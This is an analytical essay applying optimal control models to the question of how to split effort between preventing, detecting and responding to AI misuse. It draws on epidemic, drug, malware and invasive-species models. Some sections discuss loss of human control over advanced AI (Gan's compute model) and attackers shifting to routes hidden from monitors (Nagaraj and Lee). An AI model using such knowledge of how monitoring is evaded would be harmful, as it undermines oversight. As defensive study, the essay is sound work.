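A tie between two tasks can last if working on the more valuable one makes it less valuable. Suppose one team has two backlogs of abusive images, which grow equally fast and do equal damage. Clearing the larger backlog eventually makes the other one larger, so a team that always worked on the larger would switch back and forth faster and faster. A steady half-and-half split, called a singular arc, has the same effect without the switching. To find the split, the planner works out how both values change over time and chooses the division of effort that keeps them equal. The benchmark's equations do not rule out a lasting tie between prevention and response, which act on different states.

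Keeping things equal can also be a serious mistake. *Optimal control of epidemics in metapopulations* (2009) considers scarce treatment for a disease in two connected regions, where people who recover can catch it again. In its model, equalising infection between the two regions is the worst way to reduce total infection. The model divides treatment between places, so it doesn't apply directly to the three levers, but it is a good reason not to assume that an even split is the cautious choice.

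Uncertainty about the horizon can also be a reason to mix levers. *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness* (Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues, 2022) models a plant that divides its production between growing leaves and making seeds. Leaves increase later production, much as prevention reduces later harm. When the plant's lifespan is known, models of this type typically predict growth first and then a complete switch to seeds. Here, the season can end at any time after a safe period. A single switch is still best if each extra seed is worth as much as the last, but if extra seeds are worth less and less, the best plan can include a period of both, as a hedge against dying early. Effort has constant returns in this model, so the mixing comes from how seeds are valued. A misuse planner could have a similar reason to mix if the horizon were uncertain and large stocks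 of harm were disproportionately bad.

Whether rapid switching can replace a steady split depends on how returns change with effort. Suppose full effort on a lever produces 1 unit of value per week. Alternating equally between full effort and none then averages 0.5. Steady half effort also produces 0.5 under constant returns, but it produces 0.71 under square-root returns, so switching is wasteful there. The combined value of detection and response grows with the square of the effort put into them, so steady half effort produces only 0.25. Occasional sweeps with both at full strength, and prevention work in between, would do better.

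Real organisations also lose time when they switch levers. Suppose staff take two weeks to move from detection to prevention and achieve nothing during the move. If detection is worth 2 a week and prevention 3, the organisation makes up the loss six weeks after the move begins. If detection is worth 2.7, it takes 20 weeks. Organisations should therefore ignore small differences between levers unless the differences are likely to last.

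### A limit at each moment or a limit on the total

The benchmark limits effort at each moment, which suits salaried staff, whose unused hours can't be saved for later. The planner can save a fund for outside investigators, however, so effort then has a shadow price of its own. If unspent money neither grows nor shrinks, this price is constant, apart from any discounting, and the planner should spend whenever effort on a lever is worth more than the price.

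Hansen's doctoral thesis, *Applications of Optimal Control Theory to Infectious Disease Modeling* (2011), studies how to minimize the number of people who catch a disease during an epidemic. Health workers can isolate infected people and vaccinate susceptible people. Each measure has a maximum rate and a limited total supply.

If there is enough isolation capacity to run at the maximum rate throughout the outbreak, that is the best plan. If there isn't, any schedule that uses the whole supply is equally good. The reason is that everyone who becomes infected eventually recovers, dies or goes into isolation. Counting these people over the whole outbreak gives

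total isolated = (S₀ − S_T) + (I₀ − I_T) − q·ln(S₀/S_T)

S₀ and S_T are the numbers of susceptible people at the start and end, and I₀ and I_T are the numbers infected. The constant q is the rate at which infected people recover or die, divided by the transmission rate. The formula contains the total number isolated but not the dates, so the timing of isolation cannot change how many people escape infection. In optimal control terms, the value of isolating someone equals the shadow price of the supply throughout the outbreak. This is called a singular arc, and it has no single best schedule.

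In one of Hansen's examples, 10 infected people enter a population with 5,000 susceptible people, and there is enough capacity to isolate 1,450 people. Three very different isolation schedules all lead to about 4,742 infections. The one that starts late produces a shorter epidemic with a higher peak, so a planner who also wants a low peak has a reason to prefer another schedule.

For an outbreak that starts with 10 people, 1,450 places are too few because health workers cannot isolate people fast enough to stop it early. Isolating at the maximum rate throughout would take 2,072 places. In a version with a faster maximum rate, a slightly larger supply can raise the number of people who escape infection from under 500 to over 3,500, if it is just enough to continue at full rate until the outbreak ends.

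Vaccination is different because early doses are better, so the best plan is to vaccinate at the maximum rate from the start until the supply runs out or the epidemic ends. When isolation is also available, both should run at the maximum rate until one runs out. The timing of isolation now matters, but very little in Hansen's example. With 2,500 doses and 350 isolation places, the best schedules lead to 1,861 infections, and one that isolates people only after vaccination has stopped leads to 1,870.

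In Hansen's analysis, isolation and vaccination can run at once because they have separate supplies. This does not show that prevention, detection and response should share a single budget in the same way. Hansen leaves open how best to divide one pool between isolation and vaccination.

The kind of limit can change the best plan. Hansen contrasts these results with earlier work by Wickwire, who put a cost on isolation instead of limiting its supply. In Wickwire's model, the best plan was to isolate at the maximum rate for the whole epidemic or not at all.

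### What malware models add

Many published models count effort as a loss and have no shared budget. In *Optimal Patching in Clustered Malware Epidemics*, Eshghi, Khouzani and colleagues (2014) model malware spreading through a network of different kinds of device. The defender chooses how fast to distribute a patch, which protects healthy devices and may repair infected ones but uses bandwidth and energy. They prove that the value of patching falls steadily over time and reaches zero at the end of the period modelled.

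How the defender should stop patching depends on how the cost rises with the patching rate. If the cost rises in proportion to the rate, or more slowly, the defender should patch at full speed and then stop abruptly. If each increase in the rate costs more than the last, the defender should slow down gradually before stopping.

For example, suppose the maximum patching rate is 1 and the value of each unit of patching falls from 5 to 0. If each unit costs 2, the defender patches at full speed until the value reaches 2 and then stops. If patching at rate u costs u² instead, one more unit costs 2u. The defender still patches at full speed until the value reaches 2, but then sets u to half the value, so the rate is 0.5 when the value is 1.

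Ghosh and Kumar (2026), in *Internet malware propagation*, find that a mix of prevention and treatment is best even though the cost per unit of each is constant. Their defender sets one rate for protecting vulnerable devices and another for cleaning infected ones, and both stay fixed for the whole period. The best rates are 0.01 for protection and 0.08 for cleaning, which they describe as 11% of the effort for prevention and 89% for treatment. These figures depend on cost values chosen for illustration.

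Ghosh and Kumar's result is consistent with that of Eshghi and colleagues. Constant prices favour all-or-nothing choices when the defender can revise the plan at every moment, but Ghosh and Kumar's defender must keep to a fixed rate. Raising that rate has diminishing returns over a whole epidemic, because once cleaning has brought infections close to zero, more of it achieves little. It is also hard to tell from an organisation's annual accounts what kind of plan it follows, since four months of prevention followed by eight months of response would appear as a 33/67 split.

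### Do quadratic costs assume the answer?

The squared effort costs common in disease control favour mixed plans from the start. If a unit of effort is worth v and the cost is A·u², the best effort is

u = v/(2A)

Any lever with a positive value gets some effort, because the first small amount takes almost no resources. With values of 3, 2 and 1, the same A for each lever and no limit on effort, the shares are 50/33/17. Under constant returns and a fixed budget they were 100/0/0. Response's share rises from zero to a sixth, although its value is still 1.

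Saldaña, Camacho-Gutiérrez and Korobeinikov (2020) say in *Impact of a cost functional on the optimal control and the cost-effectiveness* that the main advantage of squared costs is mathematical simplicity, and that they are often hard to justify in medicine. In engineering, where the practice began, the square represents energy used. *Optimal vaccination strategy for dengue transmission in Kupang city, Indonesia* argues for squaring because cost does not rise in proportion to effect, but also calls it conventional and notes that it simplifies the analysis. Squared costs are still used in 2026, for example in *Fractional-order modeling and optimal control of lassa fever with non-pharmaceutical interventions*.

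Some kind of rising cost is a reasonable assumption. Hansen points out that vaccinating quickly probably costs more than vaccinating slowly because it takes more nurses at once, and Saldaña and colleagues mention overloaded health services. A platform that has to double its moderation team in a week would face the same problem, since it would pay overtime and hire less experienced people.

Saldaña and colleagues also tested how much the choice between squared and proportional costs matters. They modelled 100,000 people, 5% of them infected, over 100 days, with treatment as the only control and infection much more costly than treatment. They found the best plan under each type of cost, then calculated what every plan would cost under both. By their figures, someone who planned with a squared cost when the true cost was proportional would pay only about 0.004% too much. Whether the cost of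 treatment depended on the number of patients mattered far more, changing total costs by about 10%.

This is good evidence for cheap interventions, where both plans start at full effort and differ mainly in how quickly they wind down. It is weaker evidence about dividing a budget, because no other measure draws on the money for treatment. *An optimal control theory approach to non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Lin, Muthuraman and Lawley, 2010) studied more disruptive measures against influenza, such as closing schools. If cost is proportional to the strength of the measures, the best plan applies them at full strength or not at all, depending on how many people are susceptible and infected. If cost rises with the square of their strength, the best plan uses intermediate levels. The proportional cost leads to more spending on the measures and fewer deaths, so here the cost assumption affects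 the outcome as well as the shape of the plan.

Squared costs don't always prevent extreme plans either. *On Optimal Control at the Onset of a New Viral Outbreak* (2023) notes that the optimal effort often stays at its maximum for most of the period, and proposes costs that rise steeply as effort nears that maximum.

The defence justifies costs that rise with effort, but not making the first unit almost free. A more cautious model would add a flat price per unit to the squared cost. With values of 3, 2 and 1 and a flat price of 1.5, the shares of effort become 75%, 25% and 0%. A mixed plan is more convincing if it stays mixed after this change.

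### Which assumptions fit which lever?

| Assumption | Shape of the best plan |
|---|---|
| Constant returns and a fixed budget at each moment | Everything on one lever, with abrupt switches |
| Constant returns, but using a lever reduces its advantage | A steady split can be best for a while |
| Diminishing returns, with an extremely valuable first unit | Every lever always gets something |
| Diminishing returns, with a first unit of limited value | Small budgets go to one lever, and larger ones bring in others |
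| Response works only on detected misuse, with value k·d·r | Detection and response together, or neither |
| Switching takes time or money | Fewer switches, and none for small or brief advantages |
| A limited total that the planner can save | Effort when it is worth more than its shadow price; sometimes timing doesn't matter |
| Squared effort costs and no fixed budget | Every useful lever gets something |

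The decision to fund a preventive measure is often all or nothing. A developer either publishes a model's weights or keeps them, and half a data-filtering system may filter nothing. Prevention may also need to cover several models before it does much good, as the Stable Diffusion 2.0 filter suggests. Once a preventive system works, further improvements probably bring diminishing returns, so the decision about how far to refine it is more gradual.

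Diminishing returns seem most plausible for detection. A basic classifier catches crude requests, and each improved version must catch people who are better at hiding. Even basic detection has limited value, particularly if nobody acts on what it finds, so a very small organisation may be right to leave detection to others.

Response probably has nearly constant returns while there is a backlog, because one takedown takes about as much work as the next. Returns drop sharply when the known cases run out, and more effort then helps only if someone finds new ones. The product k·d·r is therefore a fair description of harm that victims never discover, but a poor one of harm they report themselves. These are judgements about how the work is done, and measured returns could show that they are wrong.

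## How should the split change as the capability spreads?

It makes sense to focus on prevention early, when there is little harm to clear up, and move to response once there is little spread left to slow. The benchmark mostly supports this. Suppose 10% of would-be misusers initially have the capability, the harm stock is 0.05, and the planner looks ten years ahead without discounting. With the earlier example values, the plan that satisfies Pontryagin's principle puts the whole budget into prevention for about 3.3 years, by which time 29% have the capability. Prevention and response then share the budget for about three months, until a third of would-be misusers have the capability. After that, the whole budget goes to response.

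| Plan | Total cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Prevention, a short overlap, then response | 5.8 |
| Response throughout | 6.8 |
| Equal split among the three levers | 9.2 |
| Detection throughout | 9.8 |
| Prevention throughout | 10.5 |

Starting with prevention leads to a total loss 14% lower than response alone. Doing nothing for three years and then responding leads to a loss of 7.6, nearly a third more than under the best plan.

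Detection gets no effort here. Response overtakes detection when H/C reaches 0.625. By the time prevention stops being worthwhile, H/C is well above that level, and it stays above it. The overlap between prevention and response is a singular arc, which is possible because response lowers its own value by shrinking the harm stock. The overlap hardly matters in practice, because switching all effort from prevention to response at about the same date does almost as well.

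### Why prevention comes first, and when it doesn't

A month of full prevention slows the spread by 60% for that month. If no more prevention follows, everyone who would have gained the capability later, a fraction 1 − C, gets it 0.6 months later than otherwise. One unit of prevention therefore avoids a·η·(1 − C) of new harm in the long run, while one unit of response removes g·H now. If the planner will spend everything on response afterwards and the horizon is distant, every unit of harm has the same shadow price whenever it arises. Prevention is then better than response when

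a·η·(1 − C) > g·H

Under the same conditions, prevention is better than detection when a·(1 − C) > b·C. In the example, this is true until C reaches about 0.55.

The speed of spread, β, appears in neither test. Fast spread leaves fewer months in which to slow it, but a month's delay still prevents the same amount of harm, only sooner. Speed does matter if the planner discounts later harm, or if the planning period ends before the capability has finished spreading.

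The order changes in some cases. A planner who inherits a harm stock of 1 while C is only 0.1, perhaps from an older tool, should respond first, because the value for response is 0.8 and the value for prevention is 0.54. Prevention becomes the better choice once the harm stock has shrunk, and response becomes better again later. A planner who starts when C and H are both 0.5 is too late for prevention and should respond immediately. If prevention barely works, with a = 0.05 instead of 0.6, detection should come first. That could happen when many copies of a capable model are already public and a developer can restrict only its own.

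### What drug epidemics add

Drug researchers asked the same question decades ago, since drug use also spreads from person to person. In *Optimal Control of Drug Epidemics* (2000), Behrens, Caulkins, Tragler and Feichtinger divide spending between prevention, which keeps people from starting, and treatment, which helps users stop. They extend an earlier model of American cocaine use so that the number of people who start depends on how many already use the drug. Prevention works best while there are relatively few heavy users, as at the start of an epidemic, and treatment works better later. It is best to spend heavily on both only for a brief period, and delay greatly raises the total cost to society.

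The order and the short overlap are the same as in the benchmark, but some of the reasons differ. *A Dynamic Model of Drug Initiation* (Behrens, Caulkins and colleagues, 2000) assumes that current users recruit new ones, while the visible suffering of heavy users puts others off. In a model like that, treating heavy users early has a less obvious drawback, because it removes a warning to others. Abusive images probably don't put off other misusers, so this reason for holding back treatment has little bearing on takedown.

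Behrens and Tragler (2001) review several cocaine models that separate light users from heavy ones. A model of AI misuse may need a similar division, because the deepfake forum that Cui and colleagues studied had a small core of producers and a larger group of requesters. The benchmark counts both groups as people with the capability.

*Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Treatment and Enforcement in Illicit Drug Control* (Tragler, Caulkins and Feichtinger, 2001) compares treatment with law enforcement. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, explains the reasoning in *DRUG WAR STRATEGY* (2001). New street dealers soon replace those in prison, so enforcement works mainly like a tax. It raises the drug's price, which discourages people from starting, encourages users to stop and reduces how much the rest consume. Treatment costs $1,700 to $2,000 per admission and has a 13% chance of ending heavy use,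 or roughly $13,000 to $15,000 per success.

If current users recruit new ones and the government acts early, it should use very large amounts of both treatment and enforcement from the start to cut the epidemic short. Otherwise it should only moderate the growth, mainly through enforcement at first, with treatment's share rising as the problem matures. Enforcement resembles prevention in that it makes the drug harder to get, so only the second case fits the obvious plan of starting with prevention.

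Support for early eradication is also hard to win. INFORMS points out that leaders have to obtain massive funding while the problem still looks small, and they may get no credit if they succeed because nobody sees the epidemic they prevented.

Caulkins and Tragler later built a model with all three levers, which Wetter (2016), in *Prevention, Treatment, and Law Enforcement in a One-State Optimal Control Model*, sets out in full. Prevention is much weaker there than in the benchmark. The fraction of new use that remains after spending w on prevention is

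0.84 + 0.16·e^(−m·w)

so even unlimited spending averts only 16% of it. With Wetter's value for m, $500 million a year averts about 10%, and doubling the spending raises that to about 14%. If a were 0.16 in the benchmark, prevention would keep the whole budget for less than a year instead of 3.3 years. The case for a long prevention phase therefore depends on AI developers having something much better than a school drugs programme.

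Wetter also tries a version in which drug use spreads logistically, like the benchmark's C. Below a threshold of about 6.9 million users, out of a possible 22.2 million, the best policy drives use down to the lowest level that control efforts can reach, while above it the best policy lets use settle at about 11 million. Wetter had to cut the assumed social cost per gram to about a third of its original value to get this result, so the numbers are only illustrative.

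When prevention becomes more effective, the optimal spending on treatment falls in the original model but rises in the logistic one.

### When early action can end the problem

The benchmark has no such threshold because C never falls. Invasive species do have one in some cases, as Boucekkine, Ruan and Sahlin (2026), in *Multilateral governance of invasive alien species management*, show with a model of two regions. Left alone, a population x in one region changes at the rate

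r·x·(1 − x/K)·(x − A)/K

where r sets the speed of growth, K is the largest population the region can support and A is a survival threshold. Below A there are too few individuals for the species to sustain itself, which biologists call an Allee effect.

For example, if r = 1 per year, K = 100 and A = 20, a population of 30 grows by 2.1 a year, so removing slightly more than 7% of it each year makes it shrink. Below 20, it dies out without further removals. At a population of 50, managers must remove more than 15% a year to make it shrink.

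Managers in the model know the size of each population and can remove the species or restrict its movement between the regions. At realistic costs, neither measure eliminates the species in finite time, and blocking all movement is generally not worthwhile. A small surviving population grows back unless the species has a survival threshold. If it does, early action can push the population into the range where it dies out, but delay can make that impossible. EU law requires strong evidence of harm before it lists a species for control, and Boucekkine and colleagues warn that waiting for that evidence could make eradication impossible.

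Their results also show that the best removal effort in a region depends only on that region's population and its shadow price. The best effort to block movement depends on the neighbouring population, how fast it migrates and the difference between the two regions' shadow prices. If the prices are equal, managers should not block movement at all, since an animal does as much damage on one side of the border as on the other. This last result doesn't apply to AI capabilities, because somebody who shares a model still has it, so stopping a copy helps even if both places are equally vulnerable.

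Most AI misuse probably has no survival threshold, because one working download link can serve any number of people and nobody can recall the files. A threshold is more plausible where misuse depends on a hosted service or on a few skilled volunteers, since a community may disband when enough of them leave. Where a threshold does exist, the drug and species models both support an intense early effort that includes response, even though the harm stock is still small.

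### Front-loading safety research

Gan's model of computing power and a model of charitable spending both deal directly with AI and timing. But they concern how advanced AI itself could go wrong, so their results apply to misuse only by analogy.

Gan starts from a lab that uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Getting from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts takes 18 months. Gan assumes a 75% chance that humans lose control along the way, a figure taken from an outside scenario. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which multiplies the danger at each later moment by e^(−S). At the initial rate of research, this knowledge halves the danger about every eight months.

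The argument for spending early is that an extra unit of knowledge cuts all later danger by the same proportion. Its value at any moment (its shadow price) therefore equals the total danger still ahead, which falls as development proceeds. Meanwhile, each percentage point of computing power becomes more valuable to customers, because the total doubles every six months and the models improve. The ratio of safety research to customer use should therefore fall by at least 10% a month, as long as neither is at a limit.

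Of Gan's plans that leave capability research at 50%, the best initially gives more than a third of all computing power to safety research. That share falls to the 5% minimum by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. The plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, while customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months. A constant share that causes customers the same loss lowers the chance to 57.7%. If the initial risk is 25%, the best plan lowers it to 14%. All of these figures follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts.

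Doing research later can be better if safety researchers' productivity grows fast enough. It has to grow by more than 5.5% a month, and faster still if the comparison includes the shrinking danger ahead and the improving service to customers. If productivity rises with the models' capability, it must increase more than 3.2-fold over the period. Gan tests a threefold increase, which isn't enough. A larger increase is conceivable if AI systems take over much of the safety research.

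The result also depends on how the model values services and measures research. Gan gives customer services the same weight at every date. In growth models where richer societies care less about extra consumption, resources shift towards safety over time. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge depends on the share of computing power spent on safety research, not the amount. If part of the learning grows with the square root of the amount, growth in computing power is no longer a reason to do research early, though the shrinking danger still is.

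Misuse has no endpoint like the one in Gan's model, but Gan finds that, if research productivity stays constant, continuing danger weakens the case for early spending without reversing it. The result is also hard to apply to misuse because knowledge never wears out in the main version of Gan's model, whereas developers have to filter the data again for each new AI model.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, models a charitable funder instead of a lab. AGI means AI with roughly human-level general ability. The funder can spend money on safety research or on influence over the companies that build AGI, and any unspent money grows. Research and influence together determine how well prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation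 matters most in the middle of the curve.

They conclude that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, when actual spending was at most 3%. The highest rate applies if AGI is likely to arrive around 2030 and making it safe is hard. If safety is equally hard but AGI is likely to arrive around 2050, the best rate is about 5% or 6%. The best schedule usually does 5% to 15% better than spending only what the capital earns, so the gain from exact timing is fairly modest.

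Research and influence each get about half of the money at first, but spending on influence later falls faster because competition makes it more expensive. The benchmark leaves out this reason for early action: the planner should use a measure sooner if it will cost more later. The even split depends on how well research and influence can substitute for each other. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money should go to research, which is cheaper under the chosen assumptions.

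Published comments on the model raise two objections. The first is that the calculation suits a funder who controls the entire safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it must predict how others will react, which makes the problem game-theoretic. The modellers called this a fair point but thought a single funder was a good enough approximation. The second objection is that some errors are large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of spending after a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is close, depends on whether the user enters money in dollars or in millions of dollars. The modellers replied that their main results assume no spending after the alarm. The exact percentages still deserve little trust, but the argument about rising prices doesn't depend on them.

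### Withholding a model as prevention with an expiry date

Keeping a model's weights private delays misusers until they find a substitute. They may steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers, buy access through a middleman or wait for a rival's release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that defenders are delayed too. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have fewer ways around the restriction than a state hacking agency does.

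Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. In the main example the rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. The share of a group still waiting after t years is e^(−rate × t):

| Years of withholding | Attackers still without a substitute | Defenders still without a substitute |
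|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% |

Under restriction, attackers get the capability sooner than defenders, so withholding the model favours attackers in this case. Releasing it after a year would give new access to half the defenders but only 39% of the attackers. Yet release may still be worse, because opportunistic misusers have almost no other way to get the capability, so restriction delays them for nearly as long as it lasts. Most people who use nudifier apps or post requests on deepfake forums probably belong to this group, which makes withholding more useful against sexual deepfakes than against state hackers.

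A simplified version of the model gives a threshold for the attackers' rate, λ\*, above which release is better than controlled access:

λ\* = ρ·θ/(1 − θ)

Here ρ is the discount rate, and θ is how much worse release would be than control if attackers could never obtain a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the capability forever. With ρ = 0.35 and θ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.525 a year, so release is better if attackers would find a substitute in less than 1.9 years on average. If θ is 1 or more, control is better however fast attackers are. If θ is zero or less, release is better even if they are slow.

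Developers can also give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later. This helps only if defenders put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. For a head start of τ years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)·τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish and λ is the attackers' rate. With Commey's main values, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time. If defenders are slow and attackers fast, with μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, the chance is 11%, and even an unlimited head start would not improve it noticeably. The delay is worth having only if somebody uses it.

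Each of the four policies that Commey compares is best under some conditions:

| Policy | When it is best, with other values held at the main example's |
|---|---|
| Controlled access only | Severe opportunistic misuse and slow attackers |
| Early access for defenders, then release | Fairly high opportunistic misuse, with large benefits from broad defensive use |
| Immediate release with safeguards | Moderate opportunistic misuse, especially with fast attackers |
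| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | Very little opportunistic misuse |

Safeguards can be worth including even though experts can remove them, because they still stop casual misusers. But they also hinder legitimate work, so minimal restrictions do better when misuse is rare.

Commey also compared the policies in 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges of values the analyst considers possible. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. The model is therefore more useful for deciding what a developer should measure before a release than for choosing a policy.

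### Restricting the capability or adapting to it

Some developers and researchers prioritise restriction. Commey describes Anthropic's policy of requiring stricter tests, safeguards and security as models cross set levels of capability. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that restriction will become less practical as training gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3. Controlling a given level of capability would eventually mean supervising very small developers, perhaps even individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

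Bernardi and colleagues want society to reduce the damage that a widely available capability can do by making harmful use harder or riskier, stopping it from succeeding, or limiting the consequences when it does succeed. Against AI-written phishing emails, for instance, a company can hide its staff's contact details, train them to spot fakes and plant false documents among its real ones. Most of this falls under detection and response, but some of it changes the world so that misuse achieves less, which the benchmark doesn't include as an option. They present adaptation as an addition to restriction.

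*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives a reason to expect a developer's lead to fade. It compares a company whose training spending grows 3.6-fold every year with someone who always spends $1,000. Better chips and algorithms multiply what each dollar buys by about 3.9 a year for both. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so by the paper's formula the gap between the two models peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. At that 3.9-fold pace, a $4.6 million training run would cost $1,000 after about six years.

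There are two problems with using this as an argument against restriction. First, Gundlach and colleagues mainly measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, and they are unsure whether their result holds for newer training methods or competitive settings. Their limited data on models of a fixed size are also inconclusive. Second, falling costs make restriction temporary, but it can still be useful. Suppose that in the benchmark a starts at 0.6 and halves every year. Prevention should still get the whole budget at first, but for only about 1.4 years instead of 3.3. The shift to response comes when 21% of would-be misusers have the capability.

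How repairable the harm is matters at least as much. If nobody can undo the harm, g is close to zero and response never becomes worthwhile. With a distant horizon and the other example values unchanged, the budget then goes to prevention until C reaches about 0.38, and to detection after that. People who favour restriction are often thinking of biological weapons, while people who favour adaptation are often thinking of fraud or disinformation, which may explain part of their disagreement.

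The time needed to build defences also affects the choice. In the benchmark, response works at full strength on the day the planner puts effort into it. Real adaptation can require new laws, trained staff and agreements between companies. If a takedown system takes two years to build and the planner will need it after 3.3 years, work has to begin by 1.3 years, when prevention is still the more valuable use of each day's effort. Restriction may provide those two years, but only if somebody starts building before there is much harm to respond to.

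## What changes when misusers adapt to the defence?

Misusers in the benchmark never react to the defence, but real misusers have moved banned models from Civitai to Hugging Face or stayed with older versions of Stable Diffusion. The benchmark's values for how much each lever achieves therefore depend on how misusers react.

Adaptation by misusers can make either prevention or response the more valuable lever. Suppose a third of would-be misusers have the capability and the harm stock is 0.5. With the earlier example values, a distant horizon and all later effort going to response, prevention and response are equally valuable, at 0.40 each. If misusers repost half of the images that platforms remove, the value of response falls to 0.20. If half of the people shut out of one model find another, the value of prevention falls to 0.20 instead. In either case, a planner who measured both levers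 before anyone had reacted would find them equally valuable.

Detection loses value when misusers reword their requests or move to a model on their own computer. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, list features that make such moves easier, including open access and weights that users can retrain. They argue that attackers often have the advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. Their framework is qualitative and contains no rule for dividing safety effort.

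### Watching one route pushes attackers to another

The published model closest to the benchmark is in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026). It covers cyberattacks on banks that use AI agents (AI systems that take actions such as moving money), not misuse in general, and all its numbers are illustrative.

In chapter 5, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a route that the defender can watch and a hidden one that leads to irreversible harm. If returns grow with the square root of effort, the hidden route's share is

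1 / (1 + (W/U)²)

where W is the return on the watched route and U is the return on the hidden one. Spending S on detection multiplies W by e^(−S). Suppose W starts at 1 and U is 0.4.

| Detection spending | Effort on the hidden route | Harm by the watched route | Harm by the hidden route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Raising detection spending from 0 to 4 cuts total harm from 1.08 to 0.40 but nearly triples irreversible harm. It therefore makes things worse overall if a unit of irreversible harm is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a unit of reversible harm.

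This depends on the attacker never giving up. Someone who loses access to a nudifier app probably won't turn to a more damaging crime, so the model fits determined groups better than casual misusers.

Nagaraj and Lee then let the defender split a budget B between detection, S, and prevention, B − S. In their example, total risk is

e^(−S) + A·(1 + S)·e^(−2(B − S))

The first term is reversible harm, which only detection reduces. The second is irreversible harm, which grows with the attacker's capability, A, and with detection, because detection shifts attackers to the hidden route. Under the best plan, none of the budget goes to detection once A reaches e^(2B)/3, where B is the budget. With a budget of 1, this threshold is 2.46. When A is 1, about a quarter of that budget should go to detection.

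Doubling the budget raises the threshold to 18.2. A well-funded defender should therefore keep monitoring against attackers for whom a poorer defender would be justified in stopping.

### A race between attackers and defenders

Chapter 6 lets the attacker's capability change over time:

A′ = A·(μ·e^(−θP) − ν)

As before, P is the stock of prevention and θ is its effectiveness. Without prevention, attackers' capability grows at rate μ − ν, where ν is the rate at which old skills and tools stop being useful. Prevention slows this growth because it leaves attackers less to gain from improving.

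The prevention stock follows

P′ = π − ξ·A

The defender adds π a year. Attackers erode the stock by finding new dangerous things to do, at a rate ξ for each unit of capability. Irreversible harm then strikes at a rate proportional to

A·e^(−θP)

Detection, which limits reversible harm, doesn't appear in this expression. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the amount of detection needed is proportional to A, since a better attacker gets past older monitors.

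Capability and prevention both stay constant when A = π/ξ and P = ln(μ/ν)/θ, but this balance is unstable, and a small change can upset it. Either prevention then grows and capability shrinks, or attackers find new options faster than the defender can close them, until no prevention is left.

With μ = 0.5, ν = 0.1, θ = 1, π = 0.3 and ξ = 0.5, the balance is at A = 0.6 and P = 1.61. A defender who starts with no prevention wins only if A starts below about 0.12. If time is in years and the defender does nothing, an attacker who starts at 0.10 passes 0.12 in about six months, and the same investment will then fail. Against an attacker who starts at 1, the defender would need to start with a prevention stock of about 2.76 to win.

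This is a stronger reason for early prevention than the benchmark gives, but it depends partly on capability going stale, and a downloaded model doesn't go stale. If ν is zero, capability never falls. Enough prevention can then still make irreversible harm increasingly rare, but only if the attacker's starting capability is below about 0.045.

### Deleting a dangerous option or reducing it

An affordance is an action that a system makes possible. A bank can remove one by building an agent that has no way to send payments. This has a fixed, one-time cost and works however skilled attackers become. Adding to P only reduces the danger, which rises again if A keeps growing and P doesn't.

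Suppose capability grows at a steady rate γ from a starting level A₀, and the defender discounts future costs at rate ρ. If each unit of capability requires c units of detection, and each unit of detection costs k a year, the total discounted cost of keeping up is

k·c·A₀ / (ρ − γ)

A defender with a total budget M can therefore afford detection only if the attacker's growth rate is no higher than

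γ\* = ρ − k·c·A₀/M

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, ρ is 10%, k is 0.5, c and A₀ are 1, and M is 8. The threshold is then 3.75% a year.

Reducing the danger can be much cheaper than increasing detection, because each unit added to P cuts the danger by the same proportion. P has to rise by only γ/θ a year to cancel the attacker's growth, while detection has to grow as fast as the attacker does. But if greater capability also opens new dangerous options, the defender has to close those too. The next table gives total discounted costs, with each unit of prevention costing 0.5 and θ = 1.

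| Attacker's growth per year | Detection that keeps up | Deletion | Reduction, no new options | Reduction, with ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3.75% | 8 | 2 | 0.19 | 4.2 |
| 9% | 50 | 2 | 0.45 | 25.5 |

If no new options appear, the cost of reduction becomes negligible compared with the cost of detection as γ approaches ρ. If new options do appear, reduction keeps only a fixed advantage and costs about half as much as detection in this example. Limiting new options is therefore as important as closing old ones.

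Nagaraj and Lee point out that the columns pay for different things. Detection limits reversible harm, while deletion and reduction address irreversible harm, so a lower price does not make one a substitute for the other. They also write that no finite budget is enough above γ\*. Their formula gives a weaker result, since at 5% growth detection costs 10, which a budget of 10 would cover. The cost becomes infinite only when growth reaches the discount rate, and only because the calculation covers an infinite period.

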